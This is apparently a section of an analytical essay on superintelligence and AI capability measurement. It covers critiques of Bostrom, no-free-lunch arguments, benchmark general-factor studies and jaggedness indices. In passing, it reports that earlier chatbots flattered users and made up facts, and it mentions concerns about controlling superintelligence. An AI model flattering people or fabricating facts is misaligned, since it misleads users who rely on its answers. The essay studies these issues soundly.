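Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made a narrower criticism than Kelly's. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as a potentially infinite quantity with one well-defined value, and even writes differential equations for it. He expected Bostrom to call this a simplification for concreteness, but thought that parts of the argument depend heavily on it, especially the expectation that AI will pass quickly from human to superhuman intelligence.

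Davis accepts Yudkowsky's point, which Bostrom had borrowed, that Einstein and the village idiot are close together on the scale. But he denies that AI must therefore move quickly from one to the other. Researchers know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the cognitive processes that all people share, because people like Einstein are rare. In his view, making a machine faster wouldn't get it there either, since a machine running at a tenth of the speed can do all the same things in ten times the time.

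Davis also separates intelligence from power. Bostrom wrote that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their enormous power over the world. Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom compares the relation between a superintelligence and a person to that between a person and a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if it were more like the relation between an elephant and a mouse.

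The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a reply titled *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. According to the reply, Bostrom called his equations illustrations and noted that one could instead represent abilities as a surface in a space of many dimensions. One of his curves becomes infinite after 18 months, but he added that physical limits would break the pattern earlier. He also wrote that if someone proved that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, we "would have no idea of what such an AI could actually do", since it might be superb at IQ puzzles and not much else.

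MIRI prefers Chalmers's version of the argument, which starts from programming ability. That version depends on whether gains in programming ability accelerate or stall, and whether other important abilities keep up. Davis could reasonably doubt both the acceleration and the keeping up. His criticism therefore weakens confident forecasts about the speed of progress, but leaves the concept of superintelligence largely unaffected.

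MIRI has the stronger argument about the value of speed. Bostrom considers it physically possible for a machine to run a million times as fast as the brain. A community of AI scientists at that speed would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years of it in a day. An opponent who has to wait even ten times as long has usually lost. But research takes more than thinking, and MIRI grants that a breakthrough might first require somebody to build a huge particle accelerator, an example Kelly also used.

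### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem seems to give mathematical support to Kelly's claim about trade-offs. David Wolpert and William Macready proved versions of it in the 1990s, showing that an algorithm's gains on one class of problems are offset by its losses on the rest. If the same were true of minds in the actual world, no system could be better than people at everything.

How much this matters depends on what the theorem averages over. In an example from *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026), an unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. A learner has seen that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11, and has to predict what 0 gives.

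About 288 quintillion rules (19 to the power of 16) fit the three observations. Exactly one in 19 of them gives 0, the answer most people would choose, and another one in 19, including a cubic formula, gives 9. In general, with *n* possible inputs, *k* possible outputs and *m* observations, *k*^(*n*−*m*) rules fit the observations, and *k*^(*n*−*m*−1) of them give any particular answer to any particular unseen input, so the fraction is always 1/*k*. If every rule is equally likely, no method of prediction does better on unseen inputs than a random guess.

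The theorem therefore averages over all possible rules and gives each the same weight. Almost all of these rules are long lists of answers with no pattern. A reader of The Intrinsic Perspective, the newsletter of the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, in effect replied to him that people do no better than lizards on that average. Yet people are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, so the theorem can hardly rule out machines that are better than people in the same way.

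People can outdo lizards because the world has structure. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary population of creatures, each born with one fixed rule. Each day the creatures are given a number, and a creature survives only if its rule gives the right answer, which is always the number itself. After three days with the numbers 4, 8 and 11, the only survivors are creatures whose rules fit all three. If the first generation contained every possible rule equally often, only one survivor in 19 gets through the fourth day, which is no better than chance. But simple circuits can compute some of the rules, and if nature produces those rules more often, the survivors do much better than chance on a simple problem like this one. They would do worse in a world where the right answers followed no simple rule.

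The theorem does rule out a learner that needs no assumptions. Experience can't supply the first assumption, because going from old problems to new ones is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies to it. Ebtekar and colleagues favour rules that short programs can compute with the information already available, but which programs are short again depends on the language they are written in. A superintelligence would need some bias of this kind, and useful ones exist, since people have one that works tolerably well.

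Hoel bases his case on a looser principle than the theorem, because he knows the theorem covers every possibility regardless of likelihood. His principle is that adapting a brain or a network to one kind of task handicaps it at others. He asks the reader to imagine a creature fitter than every existing organism in that organism's own environment. It would have to withstand more heat than bacteria at deep-sea vents, be hardier than a tardigrade and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel thinks that superintelligence, like this creature, can be defined but not built.

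The comparison sets too high a standard, because a superintelligence has to outperform people, not every specialist machine. Suppose that performance depends only on the resources a mind devotes to a task. A person divides 100 units evenly among ten tasks, giving each 10. A machine divides 2,000 units evenly among a hundred tasks, including those ten, giving each 20. The machine is much less specialized than the person but outperforms them at all ten tasks. A second machine that put all 2,000 units into one of those tasks would do better at it than the first, but the first would still outperform the person.

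Trade-offs are a stronger objection to the standard in *From AGI to ASI*, because human experts already specialize. If each of a hundred experts put 100 units into a different task, the machine would need more than 10,000 units to beat all of them. That could take a great deal of computing. Whether it would take too much depends on how steep the trade-offs are and on how often one ability helps with another, which the example leaves out.

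Hoel first published his essay in July 2017. In a later note, he admits that individual systems now do well on many tasks without the switching between modules he described. He expects to see human-equivalent "general" AI in his lifetime, but still thinks true superintelligence is impossible. The evidence so far is stronger against the idea that generalists must be mediocre than against the idea that they must have limits.

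### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

In December 2025, two of the best-known researchers in AI argued in public about whether people have general-purpose minds, which Kelly had denied. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence “complete BS”*, he thinks that the term really refers to human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialized. He said that people are terrible at chess, for example, because they lack the memory to explore many lines of play, and that their sense of being general is an illusion.

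Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in what it learns. But he argued that brains are general in the way a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is general, since in theory they can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, invented chess, science and the 747.

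The argument from Turing machines does not distinguish a person from an old desktop computer, which could also run any learning program with unlimited time and memory. The inventions are better evidence because they show how much people have done outside the tasks they evolved for, under real limits of time and memory.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, published a fuller answer in February 2026, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They deny that people have either general or universal intelligence. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, they write, its finite memory, time and attention confine people to "a tiny sliver of possible problems". They add that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess only by human standards, because it isn't difficult to write a program that beats him.

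The chess example is sound, but the sliver is weaker evidence than it looks. It is tiny relative to all possible functions, but most of those matter little, as the no-free-lunch count showed, and the sliver could include nearly every problem that anyone will ever want to solve. Goldfeder and colleagues have a stronger argument against definitions of AGI that require ability at everything computable, which Bostrom's definition does not. If a system divided a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the average share would be zero.

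Goldfeder and colleagues propose to replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", meaning AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure it by how fast it learns something new. This is close to superintelligence, since it still compares machines with people task by task and requires the machine to do better. The main difference is that the machine need not master all the tasks at once. Goldfeder and colleagues would prefer separate AIs for tasks such as protein folding and doing laundry. They also leave open how to decide which tasks are useful, so they still face the problem of choosing a list.

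LeCun and Hassabis agreed more about the technology than about the terminology. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January 2026 that both doubted large language models were a path to human-level intelligence. Later that year, however, The Decoder reported that Hassabis described humanity as being in the foothills of the singularity, while LeCun suggested that current models are not intelligent, because real intelligence appears in solving new problems without prior training.

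### Savant systems

A savant system has superhuman strengths but serious deficits, so it is not yet superintelligent by Bostrom's definition. Schneider (2024) uses "hyperintelligent" in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* to cover both savant systems and superintelligences. She finished the paper in January 2025, so her examples are GPT-4-era chatbots. They could produce ten quotations in milliseconds or write a ten-page paper in seconds. They also made up facts, flattered their users, reproduced the biases of their training data and sometimes behaved erratically, which normal adults mostly don't do.

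She still counts the chatbots as general intelligences. Dogs and octopuses are general in her sense, because they combine different kinds of information and respond flexibly to new situations. The chatbots lack "strict AGI", her term for behaviour that matches the cognitive abilities of a normal human. She doubts that any AI will ever have it, because even if engineers repaired all of a chatbot's deficits, it would still recall and write at superhuman speed, and they would have no reason to slow it down to satisfy a definition. AI could therefore go from savant systems to superintelligence without a humanlike stage in between.

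This would be true even on a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the climb with a mountain, where everyone who reaches the summit must pass the three-quarter mark but not everyone takes the same path. An AI whose strengths and weaknesses balanced out at the human level would have passed the mark without ever resembling a person. (They themselves doubt that there is a well-defined summit.)

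Schneider therefore warns that people who see strict AGI as a necessary step toward superintelligence may overlook what is happening "right before our eyes" in chatbots and the systems that companies build from them. She shares the worry about control in what she calls the Standard View, which holds that superintelligence follows soon after AGI and that people may get only one chance to control it.

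The warning applies most directly to definitions that require a close match with people, and many don't require one. Google DeepMind's 2025 definition sets only a minimum, and Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks. A system can reach such a minimum, but this may be a late signal of danger. If a system passed people at hacking in year one, at persuasion in year three and at long-term memory in year ten, anyone waiting for the last of these would be nine years late for the first. Watching the dangerous abilities separately would be safer.

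Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and predict that savant systems are much more likely than a superintelligence that beats people at virtually everything. They say people will probably keep some strengths as long as AI's architecture differs from the brain's. That is plausible, but a difference in architecture alone doesn't show where people will stay ahead, or for how long. An airliner works very differently from a bird and flies faster than any bird, but it can't land on a branch. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows a few gaps of that kind.

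## Whether AI abilities rise together

The best evidence for a single scale comes from test scores. If a model that beats another at mathematics usually also beats it at programming and biology, then one number per model loses little information, and the weights given to the tests matter less. Scores on different tests do rise and fall together across today's language models, more closely than they do across people. The reason is less clear, and the implications for how the models compare with people are much less clear.

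### Spearman's finding

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and Spearman proposed that a single quantity, *g*, explained it. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

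Researchers often use principal component analysis to measure how closely a set of scores follows one dimension. They start with a table with a row for each person or model and a column for each test.

1. They rescale each test so that its average is 0 and its variance, a measure of how spread out the scores are, is 1.
2. They find the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differ most, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first component.
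3. They divide the variance of this sum by the number of tests, which gives the share of the total variance that the component explains.
4. They look for a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that explains as much as possible of what remains, and so on.

If every pair among *k* tests has the same positive correlation *r*, the first component explains (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the variance. With a correlation of 0.5, that is 60% for five tests and about 51% for forty, so percentages from studies with different numbers of tests are not directly comparable. The weights come from the data, which removes one of the arbitrary choices in section 2, but somebody still has to choose the tests.

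Factor analysis, a related method, separates what the tests share from what is specific to each. In people, a general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in scores.

A general factor can appear in test scores without a single ability causing it. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical regularity, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes it. Spearman believed in psychological *g* and called it mental energy. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the regularity could arise without such a capacity if tests draw on overlapping sets of many small processes. Suppose a mind has 100 independent processes of equal importance, and each test uses a random 50 of them. Two tests will share about 25 processes, which produces a correlation of about 0.5, close to the human average, even though nothing in that mind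 is general. Other psychologists think that abilities start out separate and become correlated because they help one another develop.

The same caution applies to machines. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies factor analysis to language models and calls the analogy with human test-takers "mathematical (rather than cognitive)".

### The general factor in language models

Ilić and Gignac collected scores from a public repository in March 2024 and removed near-duplicate models, leaving 591. The correlations between the 12 tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. This factor was stronger than the general factor in humans. This may be partly because many of the tests were very long, which reduces random error, but the correlations among the shorter tests still averaged 0.63.

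This result is now historical, as most of the models were small even by the standards of early 2024. The tests were also limited, as nine of the 12 came from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and none tested spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac had expected to find four narrower factors beneath the general one, but that statistical model failed, and they arrived at another after exploring the data. They avoided calling their factor general intelligence and left open whether it reflected intelligence or acquired expertise.

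Krakauer asked whether the factor had changed over time. He gathered results for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks, which are standardized tests for AI. More than half of the possible scores were missing, so most of his calculations use fewer models and benchmarks. Nineteen models had scores on the same five benchmarks, which cover exam knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and PhD-level science. For these models, the first component explained 90% of the variance in scores.

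Some of the correlation between benchmarks comes from progress over time. A model from 2025 beats one from 2023 at nearly everything, so a sample that covers both years will show high correlations even if models released at the same time have quite different strengths. Krakauer therefore fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysed how far each model was above or below the line. The first component still explained 77% of the variance, and all ten correlations remained positive. This is good evidence that the factor is more than a trend in time, although 19 models is a small sample.

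He also divided the models into four periods and analysed each one separately, using four of the five benchmarks.

| Period | Models | Share explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

The paper's title refers to the fall from 92% to 64%, but the 64% figure is based on only four models. To check how often chance alone could produce such a figure, Krakauer shuffled the scores at random, which destroys any real relation between benchmarks, and recalculated the first component thousands of times. With seven models and four benchmarks, the shuffled data gave a share of 64% or more about one time in twenty. With four models, chance produces such shares more often. The figure is therefore compatible with a strong general factor, a weak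 one or none, and Krakauer calls the result only suggestive.

Another of his analyses shows no comparable fall. He added the models one at a time in order of release and recalculated the first component at each step. On the four benchmarks, the first component peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%. He replies that the many early models in this growing sample hide the trend among recent ones. That is a fair point, so this analysis can't rule out a recent decline, but it isn't evidence of one.

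Krakauer relies more on a comparison across all five benchmarks, where the share falls from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each. He attributes the fall to companies specializing their models, but there are at least two more ordinary explanations. First, the second period lasted 13 months and included both the weakest of the 19 models and GPT-4, which was more than halfway from the weakest to the strongest. Correlations tend to shrink when the range of ability does, just as height predicts basketball skill better among all adults than among professionals. Second, the average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As models approach the top of a benchmark, their scores bunch together and the remaining differences are largely noise.

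He finds further signs of specialization after removing the first component. Seven of the ten correlations are then negative, with an average of −0.24, and he reads this as a trade-off between abilities. But the calculation itself produces most of this effect. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to roughly zero, and with five benchmarks this makes the average correlation about −0.25. But competition mathematics still correlates positively with PhD-level science, and school arithmetic with programming, which suggests some narrower groups beneath the general factor.

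Later and larger samples do not show a collapse. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. The analysis covered 96 configurations with complete scores on twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use. Each configuration is a model with a particular reasoning setting, so the sample includes closely related entries. The first component explained 79.4% of the variance, and the professional benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other.

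Release date was again important, accounting for about half of the variation in Zhu's leading factor. When Zhu adjusted for date, the factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to about 60%. Later models are often better at many things, so the adjustment removes some real differences in ability along with the trend, and the factor's true strength may lie between the two figures.

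A single number still leaves out some of the differences between models. Zhu hid each professional benchmark in turn and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. With the statistical methods that worked best overall, three factors predicted the scores slightly better than one, but with some other methods one factor did better. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, reached a similar conclusion from a much larger but sparser table, with 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 23% of the scores filled in. They found that two numbers per model accounted for over 90% of the variation among models on benchmarks the models had in common. They could also use a model's scores on five well-chosen benchmarks to predict its other published scores, with a typical error of about four points out of 100.

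A four-point error is small compared with the gap between 2023 and 2026 models, but it may exceed the gap between two leading models released in the same month.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The research organization Epoch AI assumes a single dimension and uses it to compare models that never took the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which gives each model one ability and each benchmark one difficulty:

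score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_*b* × (C_*m* − D_*b*))

- C_*m* is the ability of model *m*.
- D_*b* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*.
- α_*b* is the slope, which determines how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with ability.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%.

The formula predicts that a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty will score 50% on it. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A computer searched for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones.

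Models that took several tests make it possible to place models that took different tests on the same scale. Suppose an old model took only an easy test and a new one took only a hard test. If a third model took both and scored 90% on the easy one and 20% on the hard one, its results show how much harder the second test is, so the other two models can be placed on the same scale.

The formula would fit equally well if one added 10 to every ability and difficulty, or doubled them all and halved the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the original GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has an ability of 2.65. The published index uses more benchmarks and rescales the results.

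The same gap in ability can produce very different score gaps on different tests. The formula predicts that GPT-4 will score 83% on WinoGrande and GPT-5 93%, but on an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 3, it predicts about 1% and 26%. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum post, compares the index with IQ, because the size of the intervals on both scales depends on modelling assumptions. A rise in IQ from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100. The index is therefore more reliable for ordering models than for measuring the distances between them, although Ho and colleagues give the distances some outside support. They find that ability on their scale correlates well with the logarithm of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human,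 that the model completes at a stated success rate.

The procedure would assign each model a single ability even if abilities were unrelated, so having an index is not evidence for a single scale. The evidence is how well the formula reproduces the scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it accounts for an average of 81% of the variation. Ho and colleagues write that the single-number assumption is "of course not the case", and that they adopted it to see whether the simplest method would be informative. They also admit that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two would double its influence, the same problem with counting tasks described in section 2.

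The formula's errors differ by model family. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that requires recognizing places from pictures, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines this pattern with a principal component analysis of the data behind the index, using only benchmarks created since 2023. The first component explained about half of the variance, and its largest weights were positive and fairly even. That share is lower than Krakauer's 90%, but Epoch AI used more benchmarks, of more varied kinds, and had to estimate many missing scores. The second component was only borderline statistically significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics.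 The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

For ranking recent language models, then, a single scale works well, and a second dimension improves it a little.

### A ranking of models is not a comparison with people

A general factor describes how models differ from one another, but not how they compare with people. Suppose three models and a typical person take two tests.

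| | Law exam | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 10 |
| Model B | 60 | 20 |
| Model C | 80 | 30 |
| Typical person | 50 | 95 |

Among the models the correlation is perfect, and the first component explains 100% of the variance. But B and C outscore the person on the law exam, while no model comes close to the person on the puzzles. If the person had scored 5 on the puzzles instead of 95, the component analysis would have been the same, because it doesn't include the person's scores.

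Epoch AI's formula also implies that "human level" could be many points on a scale, even if the abilities of AI systems lay perfectly on one line. If people score *h* on a benchmark, a model matches them when its ability reaches D + ln(*h*/(1 − *h*))/α, where D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. For example, if two benchmarks each have a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 2, and people score 35% on one and 90% on the other, a model reaches human level at an ability of about 0.7 on the first and about 2.1 on the second. That gap is wider than the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on Ho and colleagues' scale.

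The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* places people on Epoch AI's scale by treating groups of them as models. With all the benchmarks included, average people came out more capable than experts with PhDs. Several benchmarks consist of common-sense questions or visual puzzles that people find easy and AI has found hard, so the formula rates them as difficult and assigns high ability to anyone who does well on them. Average people had mostly taken those tests, while the experts had mostly taken science exams.

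Missing data caused part of this odd result. When the researchers filled in plausible scores for experts on the easy tests, most of the expert groups moved back above average people. For their main analysis, the researchers dropped eight of the 38 benchmarks, the ones on which people have had the greatest advantage over machines. The groups came out in the expected order only after this change, with average people at 0.55, educated non-specialists at 1.54, experts at 2.54 and top performers at 4.53. GPT-5 scored 2.81 on this version of the scale. These numbers are useful for comparing AI with people on technical exam questions, which is all the researchers claim.

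People and models can also get similar total scores while failing for different reasons. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found a general factor across ten benchmarks and 156 models. They then gave ten models tests that psychologists use on people, including a search game in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid any box already ruled out. On the harder version with pictures, eleven people who relied on their own memory averaged 0.88 out of 1. When people could see a record of their earlier moves, they were nearly perfect. The models always had that record, yet several scored close to zero. Adding a description in words raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99, although the picture already contained the same information. So people mainly had difficulty remembering the moves, while the models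 had trouble using information they had been given.

This limits how much the general factor supports the linear model, which is a claim about all minds. Chilson and Schwitzgebel said that correlations between human abilities hold at best within one species. The studies of language models establish a similar pattern within a second group, whose members have much in common. Neither pattern shows how to rank a language model against a human. The general factor does answer critics who say that "more capable" has no clear meaning even when comparing two language models.

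### Why the scores rise together

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything at once. In the "contingent" world, many abilities each take separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things.

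Two findings fit the deep world. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, tended to have higher general scores, with a correlation of 0.54. Early language models also learned many tasks by predicting the next word of ordinary text, and outperformed programs that specialists had built for those tasks, so one kind of training clearly can improve many abilities.

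Still, abilities that rise together may share a cause other than a general ability. Companies train their models on overlapping collections of text from the internet, as Krakauer notes. If a larger collection contains more law and more chemistry, a model trained on it may improve at both without getting better at reasoning in general. Money could have a similar effect, because a company that can afford more computing power can probably also pay more programmers, mathematicians and doctors to write training examples.

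Developers also know which benchmarks the public will look at. They can train for those benchmarks directly or collect similar problems, and a company that does this for forty tests will have a model that does well on all forty. The resulting correlation between scores would reflect the company's effort and might not extend to a task nobody had thought to test. Human testing has no close equivalent, since nobody raises children to do well on every part of an IQ test at once.

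The choice of tests also affects the results. Benchmarks favour tasks with easily checked answers, and many involve mathematics, programming or exam knowledge. The *ADELE technical blog*, which accompanies a method for evaluating AI, argues that the number of factors researchers find depends on the tests and models they sample. It contrasts a study that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with a 2023 paper by Ilić alone, which found only a general factor. The rule for deciding when a factor counts affects the number too. Zhu cites a study of 60 models on 44 benchmarks that used a more permissive rule and found eight factors.

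Nearly all the systems in these samples are general-purpose language models, which also makes a single factor more likely to appear. If researchers added a test of the board game Go and a dozen programs that only play Go, those programs would come first on that test and last on everything else, and the correlations between Go and the other tests would drop sharply. Leaving such programs out is reasonable for comparing chatbots, but the correlations then cover only the machines companies have chosen to build and are not evidence that all possible machines would follow the same pattern.

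Epoch AI takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on programming and on long tasks that use tools, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI thinks developers' heavy spending on specialized training data for particular industries may be stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy it if every ability improved along with the rest. This isn't decisive either, because the specialized training might also improve other abilities. Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks that weren't in their training and checking whether the results still follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell which tasks would be unusual for the models. Researchers inside a company could run a more informative experiment by training one copy of a model on a single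 skill and comparing it with an untouched copy on everything else.

Whether abilities rise together matters for the argument about an intelligence explosion. Chalmers left open how far other abilities would rise with the one that improves itself. In the deep world, an AI that became much better at programming would probably become better at science and persuasion too. In the contingent world, this would not happen automatically, and the correlations observed so far would be a poor guide because developers were deliberately improving everything together. Progress could still be fast in the contingent world. Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to adding one ability after another, provided that developers have enough data, computing power and investment for each improvement.

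## How uneven AI abilities are

The scores of language models can rise and fall together and still form a pattern very unlike a person's. Jaggedness is the unevenness of an AI system's abilities compared with the human pattern. A system that was better than people at everything by the same margin, or worse by the same margin, would not be jagged. Because people have uneven abilities too, *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compares a model with the average of many people, and calls it smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the same pattern.

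### From Moravec to the consultants

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that machines could outdo people at some tasks while struggling with others that seem basic. He found that high-level reasoning needed relatively little computation, while low-level perception needed a great deal. People now call this Moravec's paradox, but it looks less paradoxical once we stop judging difficulty by how hard a task feels. Most of us have to concentrate to play chess but not to recognize a chair, and we can infer very little from this about how much work the brain is doing in each case.

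Language models have different weak spots. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could handle complex language tasks after seeing a few examples, but it was unreliable at simple arithmetic, which ordinary computers had done perfectly for decades. So Moravec's rule isn't enough to predict where a new system will fail.

The word "jagged" comes from an experiment at the Boston Consulting Group in the spring of 2023. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, gave realistic work to 758 of the firm's consultants. One group of 385 did an 18-part task developing ideas for a new product. The other 373 worked on a business problem using figures and interviews. Everyone first did a similar task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in writing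 instructions for it.

On the product work, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, finished them 25.1% faster, and produced results that were over 40% higher in quality. Those who had done poorly on the baseline task improved on their earlier scores by 43%, compared with 17% for the others. On the business problem, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), a set of notes on the study, gives success rates of 84.5% without AI and 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with it.

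The researchers chose the business problem because it was beyond GPT-4, so the 19 points don't show how much of a consultant's work was beyond it. The experiment also tested people using a model, not the model alone. More interestingly, professionals who were free to ignore GPT-4's advice did worse on this problem with it than without it. Both assignments resembled their daily work, and many evidently couldn't tell that GPT-4 was good at one and bad at the other.

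### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose a way to put a number on this unevenness.

1. For each task *i*, find the average human score μ_*i* and the standard deviation σ_*i*, which measures how much people's scores vary.
2. Express the model's score *x_i* as a number of human standard deviations above or below the average: *z_i* = (*x_i* − μ_*i*)/σ_*i*.
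3. Choose a limit *C*, such as 3, and replace anything above *C* with *C* and anything below −*C* with −*C*. Statisticians call this clipping.
4. Take the standard deviation of the clipped scores *z′_i* over all *N* tasks. This is the jaggedness index: *J* = √((1/*N*) × Σ(*z′_i* − *z̄′*)²), where *z̄′* is their average.

The index is zero for a perfectly smooth model and can't exceed *C*. Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics exam for strong school students, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles.

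| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (out of 15) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (*z* = +1.99) | 14.25 (*z* = +2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% (*z* = −1.02) | 75% (*z* = +0.47) |
| Average *z* | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the mathematics score is (13.20 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99 and the visual score is (41 − 64.2)/22.8 = −1.02. Their average is 0.49, and each score is about 1.50 away from it, so the index is 1.50. With only two tests, the index is always half the distance between the two scores. That distance was 3.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.82 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the newer model was smoother as well as more capable on these tests.

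Morris and colleagues offer this only to illustrate the method, and two tests could hardly support a conclusion about either model. The index was also likely to fall as models improved, because the tests' maximum scores made the gap between mathematics and visual reasoning likely to shrink. After Gemini 2.5 Pro, the mathematics score could rise by only about half a standard deviation, while the visual reasoning score could rise by 2.6. Full marks correspond to 2.50 standard deviations on AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, so a model with perfect scores on both tests would still have an index of 0.47.

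The index depends as much on the human baselines as on the ceilings. Morris and colleagues treat the people who take AIME as experts, but use a general average for the puzzles. If ordinary adults had set the baseline for mathematics too, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably have reached the limit of 3, and its index would have been about 2.0. The index also depends on the choice of tests. On nine tests, eight like AIME and one like ARC-AGI-1, the same model would have an index of 0.95.

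Clipping stops one very high score from dominating the index, but it also hides unevenness far above the human level. A model that was 3 standard deviations better than people at vision and 30 better at mathematics would get an index of zero. Morris and colleagues accept that the limit is somewhat arbitrary, and suggest tying it to the 99th or 99.9th percentile of human performance. That would make the limit easier to explain, but the index would still be useful mainly for systems whose abilities are not too far from ours.

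The ten-ability AGI score from section 2 covers a wider range of abilities. The standard deviation across the ten abilities was 2.7 points for GPT-4 and 3.1 for GPT-5, so by this measure the newer model was slightly more uneven. But GPT-5 also had a much higher average, and the standard deviation divided by the average fell from about 1.0 to 0.55. Neither measure deserves much weight, since no ability can score more than 10 points, but together they show that which model is "more jagged" can depend on the measure, even when everybody agrees on the scores.

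### Profiles on eighteen scales

A benchmark usually mixes several demands, so an average score can hide which ability the model lacked. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, separated the demands by rating 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, five cover kinds of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. Each runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. For example, the well-known puzzle about where Sally will look for her marble, which somebody moved while she was away, might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for working with quantities. GPT-4o rated the questions from written instructions, and its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people.

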